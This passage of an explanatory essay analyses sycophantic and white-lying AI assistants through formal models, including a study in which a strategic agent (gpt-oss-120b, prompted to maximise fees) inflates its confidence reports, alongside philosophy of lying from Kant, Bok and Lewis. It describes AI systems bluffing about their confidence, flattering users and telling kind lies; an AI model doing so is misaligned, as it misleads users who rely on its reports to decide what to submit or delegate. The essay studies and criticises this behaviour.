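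The model covers one yes-or-no question and a user who reasons without mistakes. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that it doesn't show how often such spirals happen to real people. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised that people are. That argument is strong for the naive user, whose rate of spiraling reaches 50%, but much weaker for the informed user, whose rate stays close to the error rate that 99% confidence allows anyway. If warned users often spiral, the cause is probably something the ideal reasoner lacks, such as wishful thinking or a wrong idea of how the assistant behaves.

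### An agent that reports its own confidence

The users described so far only had to form a belief. In the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, the user hears how confident an AI agent, such as a coding assistant, is and then decides whether to hand it a task. Completing the task is worth 1 to her. Doing it herself always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, which leaves her 0.50. Delegating carries a fee of 0.10, and the agent may fail.

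The agent knows its chance of success, which is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 to the user on average, and delegating a hard one 0.05, so she wants to delegate only the easy ones. The agent reports high or low confidence and collects a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, with 80% of tasks being easy for an able agent and 20% for a less able one.

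Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium for strategic agents. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would assume that an agent that reported high confidence and failed had been unlucky on an easy task, as happens 15% of the time. A failed bluff would then not hurt the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent with a hard task would report high confidence and take the fee.

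Once the user expects some bluffing, failures hurt the agent's reputation, but this only partly restrains it. In the final round, the agent has no future fees to protect, so every strategic agent reports high confidence if high reports lead to delegation. In the first round, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure also bluffs every time. If one failure would lose the agent its next fee, bluffing on a hard task earns the present fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then does best to bluff every time if the present fee makes up more than about 46% of the two fees' combined value to it. A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time, and does so more often when the user trusts it more.

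The user also sees how the agent performs only if she delegates the task. If the agent says it will probably fail and she doesn't delegate, she can't check whether it was right, just as a writer who shelves a story after harsh feedback never finds out whether a magazine would have taken it.

### Measuring the bluff

Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model would report by putting gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. They gave it the true chance of success on each task, so any distortion had to come from the incentives. Over 3,999 valid replies, it reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a flattery rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, nearly the same as for praise from the 50% flatterer.

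The model bluffed less than theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. When asked to estimate its payoffs, its estimates implied that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time when she was certain to accept. Its choices were mostly consistent with those estimates, so a model that predicted users better might well bluff more.

The instructions told the model to act as a strategic agent and maximise its fees, and stated that such an agent's signal "need not match its true probability". The experiment therefore measured how the model lies when its role permits and rewards lying, and it provides little evidence of how often the model would inflate its confidence unprompted.

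In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of being right. Asked plainly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the answers right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% while its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons that Arghal and colleagues couldn't identify. The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers roughly halved, from 0.285 to 0.139, and more than half of the reports were exactly 1.0. The incentive to sound confident thus compressed the model's confidence scores as well as inflating them, and a user could correct only the inflation.

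### Recoverable and unrecoverable losses

Arghal and colleagues used the measured reporting rule to calculate how much the bluffing harms two kinds of user. The naive user takes reports at face value, while the sophisticated user knows the reporting rule and has accurate beliefs about how many agents are honest and able. Harm here means how much each user would gain from access to an agent that always reported honestly.

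Averaged over situations in which 10% to 90% of agents are honest, the naive user loses 68% of those gains and keeps about 32%. The sophisticated user keeps about 52%, because knowing about the flattery recovers 29% of the naive user's loss. The other 71% of that loss is destroyed information, which neither user can recover.

The split depends heavily on how good the agent is. We can see why by applying the measured rule to a single task, assuming every agent is strategic. The user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one.

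| Share of tasks that are easy for the agent | Gain per task with honest reports | Naive user's gain | Sophisticated user's gain | Share of the naive user's loss that is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.125 | About 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 100% |

With a poor agent, a user who knows about the bluffing benefits because she stops delegating. She avoids a large loss but misses the small gain that honest reports would have given her. With a good agent, her best response to a high report is still to delegate, exactly as a naive user would, even though she knows that some of the tasks she hands over are hard and can't tell which. In the middle row, the report raises the chance that a task is easy from 50% to 64%, which makes delegating almost exactly as good as doing the work herself.

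Arghal and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty. The share of the loss that users could not recover rose from 59% when a tenth of agents were honest to 95% when nine tenths were. The more trustworthy the agents are, the less a user can gain by being suspicious of them. A warning label on a flattering assistant would thus help users most when the assistant's approval is least informative.

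The naive user's loss also depended on the prompt, ranging from 68% to 85% across the several ways Arghal and colleagues asked the model for its report. The 68% came from the prompt that made the model work out its payoffs before reporting, but two assumptions raise that figure. The researchers applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, which bluffed somewhat less when tested, and they assumed that all strategic agents bluff in the second round. Other fees or success rates would give other percentages.

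### When scepticism costs more than trust

If a user's beliefs about the agents are accurate, knowing the reporting rule never makes her worse off. But a user who knows the rule and misjudges the agents can do worse than one who believes every report.

In one of Arghal and colleagues' examples, a sophisticated user earns less than a naive one. Users think that half of agents are honest and half are able. In fact all the agents are able and strategic, and they bluff on half of their hard tasks in the first round and on all of them in the second. Both users begin by delegating whenever the agent reports high confidence, and both earn 0.655 in the first round. After a failure or a low report, the sophisticated user decides that the agent is probably not able and stops delegating. She earns 0.576 in the second round, while the naive user, who keeps following high reports, earns 0.61.

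The sophisticated user is right that the agent bluffs, but she goes wrong by underestimating its ability. She also stops using an agent when it truthfully admits that a task is too hard for it. Across the situations that Arghal and colleagues measured, with no honest agents, the naive user came out ahead whenever more than 73% of agents were able. When fewer than 64% were, the naive user would have done better without an agent.

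The equivalent mistake with praise is to underrate one's own work. Suppose a novelist's drafts are ready 80% of the time, but she modestly puts the figure at 30%. She knows that her assistant is the 50% flatterer, so she calculates that a compliment raises the chance to 45%, and she never submits. The true chance is 88%. Out of 1,000 drafts, the assistant would praise 760 good ones and 100 bad ones, so she would do far better if she trusted the praise and submitted all 860 than she does by submitting none.

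Some evidence from real users also suggests that rejecting a flattering assistant's advice would be a mistake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to the standard model, which was measurably sycophantic, made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the depolarising effect. People presumably benefited from the information in the replies as well as from any verdict, so the result doesn't show that the model's approval was informative. It does show that, at least in tasks like these, users who stop listening because of the flattery could lose more than they gain. The paper warns that politics and conflicts between groups may be different.

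### From confidence to praise

A report of confidence resembles praise in the ways that matter most for the model. The user can't check it before she acts on it, and a favourable report earns a reward whether or not it is true. Reporting high confidence on a hard task is much like calling a weak story excellent.

Inflated praise for a story is harder to detect than a coding agent's false claim that its program works. The user of a coding agent soon sees whether the program works, and the risk of being caught is the only thing that restrains a strategic agent in the first round. A writer may wait months for a magazine's answer, and magazines reject plenty of good stories, so a rejection is weak evidence that the assistant lied.

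Arghal and colleagues' agent is also rewarded differently from a chatbot trained on user ratings. The agent earns nothing unless the user delegates to it, while the chatbot can be rewarded for a compliment that the user enjoys and then ignores. Discounting praise can therefore discourage the agent from flattering users, since it loses its fee when nobody believes it, but wouldn't necessarily discourage a chatbot whose users still like being praised.

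The Confidence Game also assumes that the agent knows the truth about its chances. An assistant may not know whether a short story is good, and such gaps in knowledge can be large, as when models missed most of the errors planted in scientific papers. Removing every incentive to flatter therefore wouldn't supply all the information missing from a compliment, because the assistant never had some of it.

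If a model's first answer leaves out information it has, a different question may recover it. In the mathematics test, the same model separated its right answers from its wrong ones about twice as well when the researchers asked plainly as when they asked inside the game. The researchers could remove the incentive by deleting it from the prompt, but a user cannot change what training has rewarded. Arghal and colleagues add that a provider could also push reports the other way, through instructions the user never sees.

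## An assistant that tells only occasional white lies

In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, flattery in only one reply out of ten was enough to make unsuspecting users falsely certain more often. A kind friend may lie less often than that. She tells the truth about nearly everything, but when the author of a weak story has had a terrible week, she calls the story lovely. This is a white lie, a deliberate falsehood meant to spare or please the listener. If an assistant did the same, would its praise still be reliable testimony, which users could believe on its word alone?

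### How many false compliments are tolerable

If an assistant praises every good draft, and a writer wants to be 90% sure that a praised draft is good, the assistant can give at most one false compliment for every nine deserved ones. If 3 in 10 drafts are good, the assistant gives 300 deserved compliments per 1,000 drafts and can also praise about 33 of the other 700, a flattery rate of 4.8%. If only 1 in 100 is good, it gives 10 deserved compliments and can praise about one of the other 990, a flattery rate of 0.11%.

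| Share of drafts that are good | Highest flattery rate if praise is to be right 90% of the time | Highest flattery rate if praise is to be right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 11% | 1% |
| 3 in 10 | 4.8% | 0.43% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Some users ask whether they have achieved something much rarer than a good short story, as Allan Brooks did with his supposed mathematical discovery. If one such claim in a million is right, an assistant whose confirmations are 90% reliable can confirm only one in nine million of the wrong ones.

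These limits cover honest mistakes as well as lies. Models missed so many planted errors in scientific papers that some assistants probably exceed 4.8% through mistakes alone, in which case a few white lies make little difference. Raising the flattery rate from 30% to 31% lowers the chance that a praised story is good only from 58.8% to 58.0%. White lies do proportionally more damage when the assistant is otherwise a good judge. Raising the rate from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the share of compliments that are false, from 2.3% to 4.5%.

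### One answer in a hundred

Suppose a company promises that no more than 1% of its assistant's answers are white lies. Most questions, such as what the boiling point of ethanol is, give no occasion for one. Suppose also that a tenth of all answers judge the user's work, and that all the white lies are among them. Then 100 of every 1,000 answers are verdicts, and 10 of those can be lies without breaking the promise. If 30 of the 100 drafts are good, and the assistant praises those and 10 of the other 70, its praise is right 75% of the time.

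A 1% limit on white lies across all answers allows a larger share of the assistant's verdicts to be false when it gives fewer of them. If only one answer in 70 judged the user's work, the assistant could praise every bad draft without exceeding the limit.

The lies can also cluster among certain users. Suppose half of the writers sound hopeful, their drafts are no better or worse than the others', and the assistant lies only to them. It then praises 2 in 7 of their bad drafts, and its compliments to them are right 60% of the time, while its compliments to everyone else are always right. An assistant that lies out of kindness would tend to produce this pattern, because honest criticism hurts hopeful writers most.

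Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, raise a similar worry about tests that average over many statements. A system can score well on such a test and still make a strategically chosen false statement, like a person who is scrupulously truthful to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. A writer therefore needs to know the error rate for verdicts on work like hers, which an average over all answers can hide.

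### After a white lie comes to light

A user who checks the assistant's verdicts can estimate how often it lies. If she starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, her estimate is the number of lies plus one, divided by the number of verdicts plus two. After 20 truthful verdicts it is 1/22, or 4.5%. If the next verdict is a white lie, it rises to 2/23, or 8.7%. She would need 21 more truthful verdicts to bring it back to 4.5%.

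The discovery also affects compliments she can't check. If the assistant praises all good drafts, and 3 in 10 drafts are good, the chance that such a compliment is deserved falls from 87% to 78%. Even after 200 truthful verdicts, one white lie roughly doubles her estimate of how often the assistant lies, from 0.50% to 0.99%.

The change is much larger for someone who expected complete honesty. Suppose she was 90% sure the assistant never told white lies, and spread the other 10% evenly over all possible rates. After 20 truthful verdicts, she would estimate the rate at 0.02%. One white lie would raise her estimate to 8.7%, the same figure as before, because it would rule out complete honesty.

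This calculation assumes that she can recognise the lie. But a false compliment may also be a mistake, and most false compliments about stories are never discovered. When one goes undiscovered, her estimate stays too low.

People also seem to forgive kind lies more readily than the calculation suggests. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) found in several studies that people were more willing to hand money to a partner in a trust game if the partner had told a lie to help someone. Intentions mattered far more than deception for this kind of trust, which is trust in the partner's goodwill. But the same kind of lie reduced trust in a game that measured whether people would rely on a partner's statements without verifying them. A writer deciding whether to submit her story needs to be able to trust the assistant's statements in this second way, because a well-meaning assistant can still be wrong about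 the story.

### Lies that depend on other people's honesty

A white lie comforts only a listener who expects the truth. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about false promises in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his example, a man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. Kant argues that if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so the man's own promise would not get him the money.

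Textbooks often turn this into a broader claim. LibreTexts' *Immanuel Kant*, for example, concludes that if everyone were free to lie, we could never trust anything anyone said. But people who are free to lie don't always do it, and praise can stay informative despite a little lying. Praise would comfort nobody if every friend praised every weak story. But if friends lied only to authors in real distress, perhaps 3 weak stories in 100 would get false praise, and a compliment would still be right 93% of the time. Whether a white lie defeats itself in Kant's sense depends on how many cases its rule covers.

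Kant also objected that a liar violates a duty to himself, however few lies he tells. But he left one case of flattery open. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) collects the puzzles that Kant added to his discussions of particular duties in 1797. In one, an author asks a reader, "How do you like my work?", and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author expects.

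AskPhilosophers finds it significant that Kant didn't forbid the lie, because he surely would have if he had been convinced that it was wrong. Ramsauer thinks the puzzle illustrates how people excuse themselves, since wanting to avoid an awkward moment can seem like a good enough reason to lie. On either reading, the author can't learn anything from the reply, because a reader who is afraid to hesitate will praise good and bad books alike.

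Kant's puzzle concerns untruths told purely out of politeness, and AskPhilosophers notes that this excludes lies that also benefit the speaker. An assistant's compliments may not count as purely polite, because training on ratings can reward the assistant for giving them.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok objected that people who defend white lies consider them one at a time. Even if each lie does only a tiny amount of harm, the whole practice may do more. Liars are also poor judges of what is harmless, and people who accept small lies have trouble agreeing on which lies are small. According to The New York Review of Books, Bok pointed out that people apply the term "white lie" to many lies that go well beyond it, including those they tell on the spur of the moment. According to *Lying*, a Western Washington University review of the book, she saw liars as free riders who want the benefits of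 lying without the risk that others will lie to them.

One of Bok's examples was the inflated letter of recommendation. Once most letters exaggerate, an honest one harms the candidate, just as a four-star rating came to harm workers on the online labour market.

Many people tell a few white lies all their lives without telling more serious ones, so Bok's slide is not inevitable. It is more likely with an AI assistant. If people give high ratings to kind lies, each round of training on those ratings will make the lies more frequent unless the company measures their rate and keeps it low.

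The philosopher David Lewis used this kind of mutual reliance to explain how a community comes to use a language. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people are truthful, saying a sentence only if they believe what it means, and trusting, believing what they hear. Each person expects this of the others and so has a reason to do the same.

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis required only that almost everyone conform, so a few white lies don't threaten a language. They can still change the meaning of a single word. If nearly everybody called weak stories "excellent" and every listener knew this, the word would no longer mean excellent, so using it for a weak story would no longer be a lie or comfort the writer. Occasional white lies work because most people who use the word still mean it.

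Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a common interest in communication sustains Lewis's convention. Friends share that interest because each of them is sometimes the listener. Lewis also accepted that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract, in a passage used as an essay topic in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014). An assistant trained to win high ratings has neither of these reasons to be truthful unless the company supplies one, for example by rewarding accuracy.

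Lewis's first version required only truthfulness, and he later added trust. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether there was a good reason for the change. Praise inflation suggests one, because users accustomed to flattery would discount even an honest "excellent", as in the model with lying costs, and the word would still not convey what it meant.

### A source that is usually right

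Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, allows more error. It counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A user could therefore be justified in believing an assistant that is right nine times in ten, whether its errors are lies or mistakes. Lewis's standard is stricter about lies. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his description of truthful speakers, who "try never to utter" untrue sentences. An assistant with a policy of telling occasional white lies fails this standard however rarely it lies, because it isn't trying to avoid all untrue sentences.

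Reliabilists have to say which process the user is relying on, a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. In the example where white lies make up 1% of answers, the assistant is 99% reliable if we count all its answers, 90% if we count only its verdicts on people's work, and 75% if we count only its compliments. Its criticism is 100% reliable, since it never criticises a good draft. A user should go by the narrowest group of answers that she can recognise and has figures for. She can recognise a compliment when she receives one, so 75% is a better guide for her then than 99%.

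She also can't recognise every group that affects how reliable a compliment is. If the assistant lies only to writers who sound hopeful, her compliment may be only 60% reliable, but to work that out she would have to know about the policy and that she sounds hopeful.

### Politeness, exceptions and encouragement

Some untruths mislead nobody. Kant gave the example of ending a letter with "your obedient servant", and The New York Review of Books adds "yours sincerely". People used these phrases regardless of what they felt, and everyone knew it. If an assistant opened every reply with "What a great question!" and all its users knew this, the phrase would be just as harmless.

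But users have to recognise the formula. Experienced users may, but a newcomer could take "What a strong draft!" for an honest judge's verdict. She would then put the chance that her story is good at 89%, when it is still 30%. Formulas in letters are easy to spot because their place and wording are fixed, whereas a compliment on the symbolism in the third paragraph looks like a judgment. The review also counts telling a sick person that he looks better among the untruths that seem harmless, but a patient could easily believe this and put off calling his doctor.

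If users know which topics an assistant lies about, they can still trust it on others. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reassures someone about a haircut. If an assistant lied only about haircuts, and its users knew this, they could believe its verdicts on short stories as much as before. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) proposes a similar rule for people, who should lie only where an unusually honest person would and tell the truth when asked in what circumstances they would lie. Listeners who know those circumstances can rely on what the speaker says in others. He warns that even these listeners won't have the exceptions in mind every time, so a speaker should tell only lies that she could defend to someone who had never heard of the rule.

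It is often hard to tell whether a case falls under the exception. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* reports that most people approve of telling a bride on her wedding day that she looks beautiful, but disagree about saying the same to a friend trying on unflattering new clothes who would be better off without them. An assistant might likewise be kind about finished work and candid about work the writer can still change. But "What do you think of my story?" could refer to either. If the assistant mistakes one draft in five for finished work and praises it, its compliments to people about to submit a story are right only 68% of the time.

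Current models may be poor at making this distinction. *TactfulToM* (2025) tested whether language models understand white lies in conversations between people. The models struggled to infer the motives behind the lies, and did much worse when explaining a lie in their own words than when choosing from a list of answers. Later models may do better, but the writer still can't see how the assistant classified her question, so she has to allow for its mistakes.

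A kind motive doesn't make a lie harmless. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity, to shift a model between white lies and malicious ones. The method treats the two as opposites, based on whether the intention is helpful or harmful. But a well-meant compliment does harm if it leads a beginner to spend a year sending out a story that isn't ready, and steering a model towards white lies would not prevent that.

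Listeners seem aware of this risk. According to the press release from Chicago Booth, people who are told such paternalistic lies tend to doubt the liar's intentions, feel their autonomy has been violated, or think the liar misjudged what they wanted. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, found that people accept some kind lies but still prefer unconditional honesty. Participants placed more trust in people who told the truth without first finding out how it would affect the listener than in people who checked first. This preference weakened when participants were certain that checking would not lead to harmful lies. An assistant that considers each user's feelings before deciding whether to be honest is in the less trusted group, unless its users can be certain that this won't lead to harmful lies.

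A user can remove the uncertainty by asking for encouragement. If she types "Just cheer me on tonight", she knows that the praise isn't evidence about her story. Evans and colleagues treat fiction the same way, since a warning that a story is coming makes its false sentences harmless. They add that the warning doesn't excuse a false statement a week later. This limit matters for assistants that remember earlier conversations or follow standing instructions. A writer who asked for support in March might have forgotten by May, when she asks whether to submit.

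Anyone else who reads the praise, such as a literary agent, may not know about the request. The assistant could avoid both problems by labelling its encouragement in each reply. It could also encourage her truthfully, for example by pointing out what has improved since her last draft.

Most people seem not to want false encouragement by default. Nautilus reports a study in which participants chose between an honest evaluator and one who would lie to spare their feelings, and 70% chose the honest one for themselves. A substantial minority did not, but an assistant that lied to everyone to please that minority would make its praise less reliable for the majority.

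### Saying nothing instead

An assistant that never lies might still spare people's feelings by withholding its opinion. Two 1981 papers, one by the economist Sanford Grossman and one by the economist Paul Milgrom, explain why this often fails, using the case of sellers who can keep quiet about a product's quality but can't lie about it. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that tells only the truth and wants a writer to think well of her story.

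Suppose a story's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the writer drew no conclusion from silence, she would estimate 0.50, and the assistant would do best to reveal the quality of every story above 0.50 and keep quiet about the rest. But she would then realise that silence meant a quality below 0.50, and lower her estimate to 0.25. The assistant would now do better to reveal the quality of a story at 0.40, so silence would come to mean a quality below 0.25, and her estimate would fall to 0.125. This continues until the assistant stays silent only about the worst possible story. Kant's author draws the same conclusion when he takes the slightest hesitation as an insult.

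Silence is less informative if the assistant might have no opinion. If the writer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has an opinion of her story, silence lowers her estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41, and the assistant can hide its opinion of every story below 0.41. If she thinks the chance is 90%, silence lowers her estimate to 0.24. An assistant known to be good at judging fiction can therefore conceal less by declining to judge.

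How much a user can learn from a lack of praise also depends on what she asked. If she asked only for a spelling check, she can learn little. If she asked whether her story is good and got only spelling corrections, she can learn a good deal, though she may not notice the omission and may take the silence for approval.

If an assistant always refuses to answer a certain kind of question, its refusals are uninformative. Evans and colleagues recommend this policy for private information. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who never discloses which submarines carry nuclear weapons, so a refusal reveals nothing about any particular submarine. He says the method fails for everyday questions because a person who wanted to be able to hide what he did last night would have to refuse to answer on ordinary nights too. To conceal its opinion of bad stories, an assistant would also have to refuse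 to judge excellent ones, and its users would learn nothing about either.

*The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers focused on their own guilt, and listeners on whether the deception helped or harmed them. This is a point in favour of white lies over silence, but it doesn't show that listeners would rather have a kind lie than the truth.

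Emma Levine, who studies deception, told Hidden Brain about a medical technician who had kept quiet, and said we forget where other people's minds go when we are silent. She thought the technician could have said that the kidney did not look as expected, but that a trusted doctor would interpret the result. That would have been true and fairly reassuring. An assistant has an easier task than the technician, who may not have been allowed to comment. It can write that a story isn't ready, name the main reason, and suggest what to revise first.

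### One policy for millions of users

Evans and colleagues warn of "one system telling personalised lies to millions of people". If an assistant gives 10 million verdicts a day and 10% of them are white lies, it tells a million white lies a day. A million human friends who each told one a day would tell just as many, so the number of lies doesn't distinguish an assistant from human friends.

An assistant's white lies differ from a friend's partly because a single decision determines all of them. Kant's question about what would happen if everyone followed the same rule is hypothetical for a friend, who decides only for herself. It is close to a practical question for a company, whose policy applies in every conversation. A friend can also make exceptions using years of knowledge about one person, while an assistant often has to guess from a few lines of text. If its guesses are systematically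 wrong, they are wrong for a great many people at once.

Discovering an assistant's white lie also gives every user a reason to doubt its compliments, including users it has never lied to, whereas a friend's white lie is mainly evidence about that friend.

On the other hand, outsiders can measure an assistant's policy far more accurately than a friend's. If researchers submitted 2,000 drafts of known poor quality and the assistant praised 1 in 7, they would know its flattery rate for such drafts to within about 1.5 percentage points. Evans and colleagues note that companies could also test a system before release and record its statements for later review, which people would find intolerable if done to them.

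"Truthful AI" argues for holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people. It notes that avoiding every white lie is mentally demanding for people, and that a person's freedom to lie protects privacy and free speech in a way that an assistant's does not. The usual restraints on lying are also weaker for AI, because an assistant need not care about its social standing, and any penalty falls indirectly on whoever deployed it. The paper proposes a ban on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out white lies, as well as false impressions created with technically true statements.

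Evans and colleagues would allow some tightly controlled exceptions, provided that AI systems are truthful about the broad circumstances in which they might state falsehoods. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule and the economic models in which the flatterer commits to a known rule. Such disclosure suits undercover police work better than white lies because, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, a white lie benefits the listener only if she is largely unaware of it. If a company announces that its assistant may lie to people who seem upset, an upset writer who reads the announcement will doubt her compliment and lose the comfort too. A vaguer announcement would preserve more of the comfort but leave her less able to judge which compliments to doubt.

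Critics of truthfulness standards reply that a system trained to please could obey a ban on false statements and still flatter users by choosing which truths to tell. Users who knew about the ban might also trust the system more, even though its flattery would be harder to notice. In Chandra and colleagues' study, informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true evidence than to one that invented claims. Evans and colleagues accept that people who trust AI statements more will take bigger risks on the few that are false, and they recommend extra checks where the stakes are high.

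Praise is especially hard to regulate with a ban on literal falsehood. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that ordinary language is too ambiguous for such a ban to do all that its supporters hope. For example, an assistant could call a middling story "excellent" and defend the word as meaning excellent for a first attempt, so a judge would struggle to call the compliment false.

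Testing what readers conclude would avoid that argument. Researchers could show people the assistant's replies to good and bad stories, without the stories, and ask them to estimate how good each story was. If readers rated the bad stories nearly as high as the good ones, the assistant would have misled them even if every sentence was defensible.
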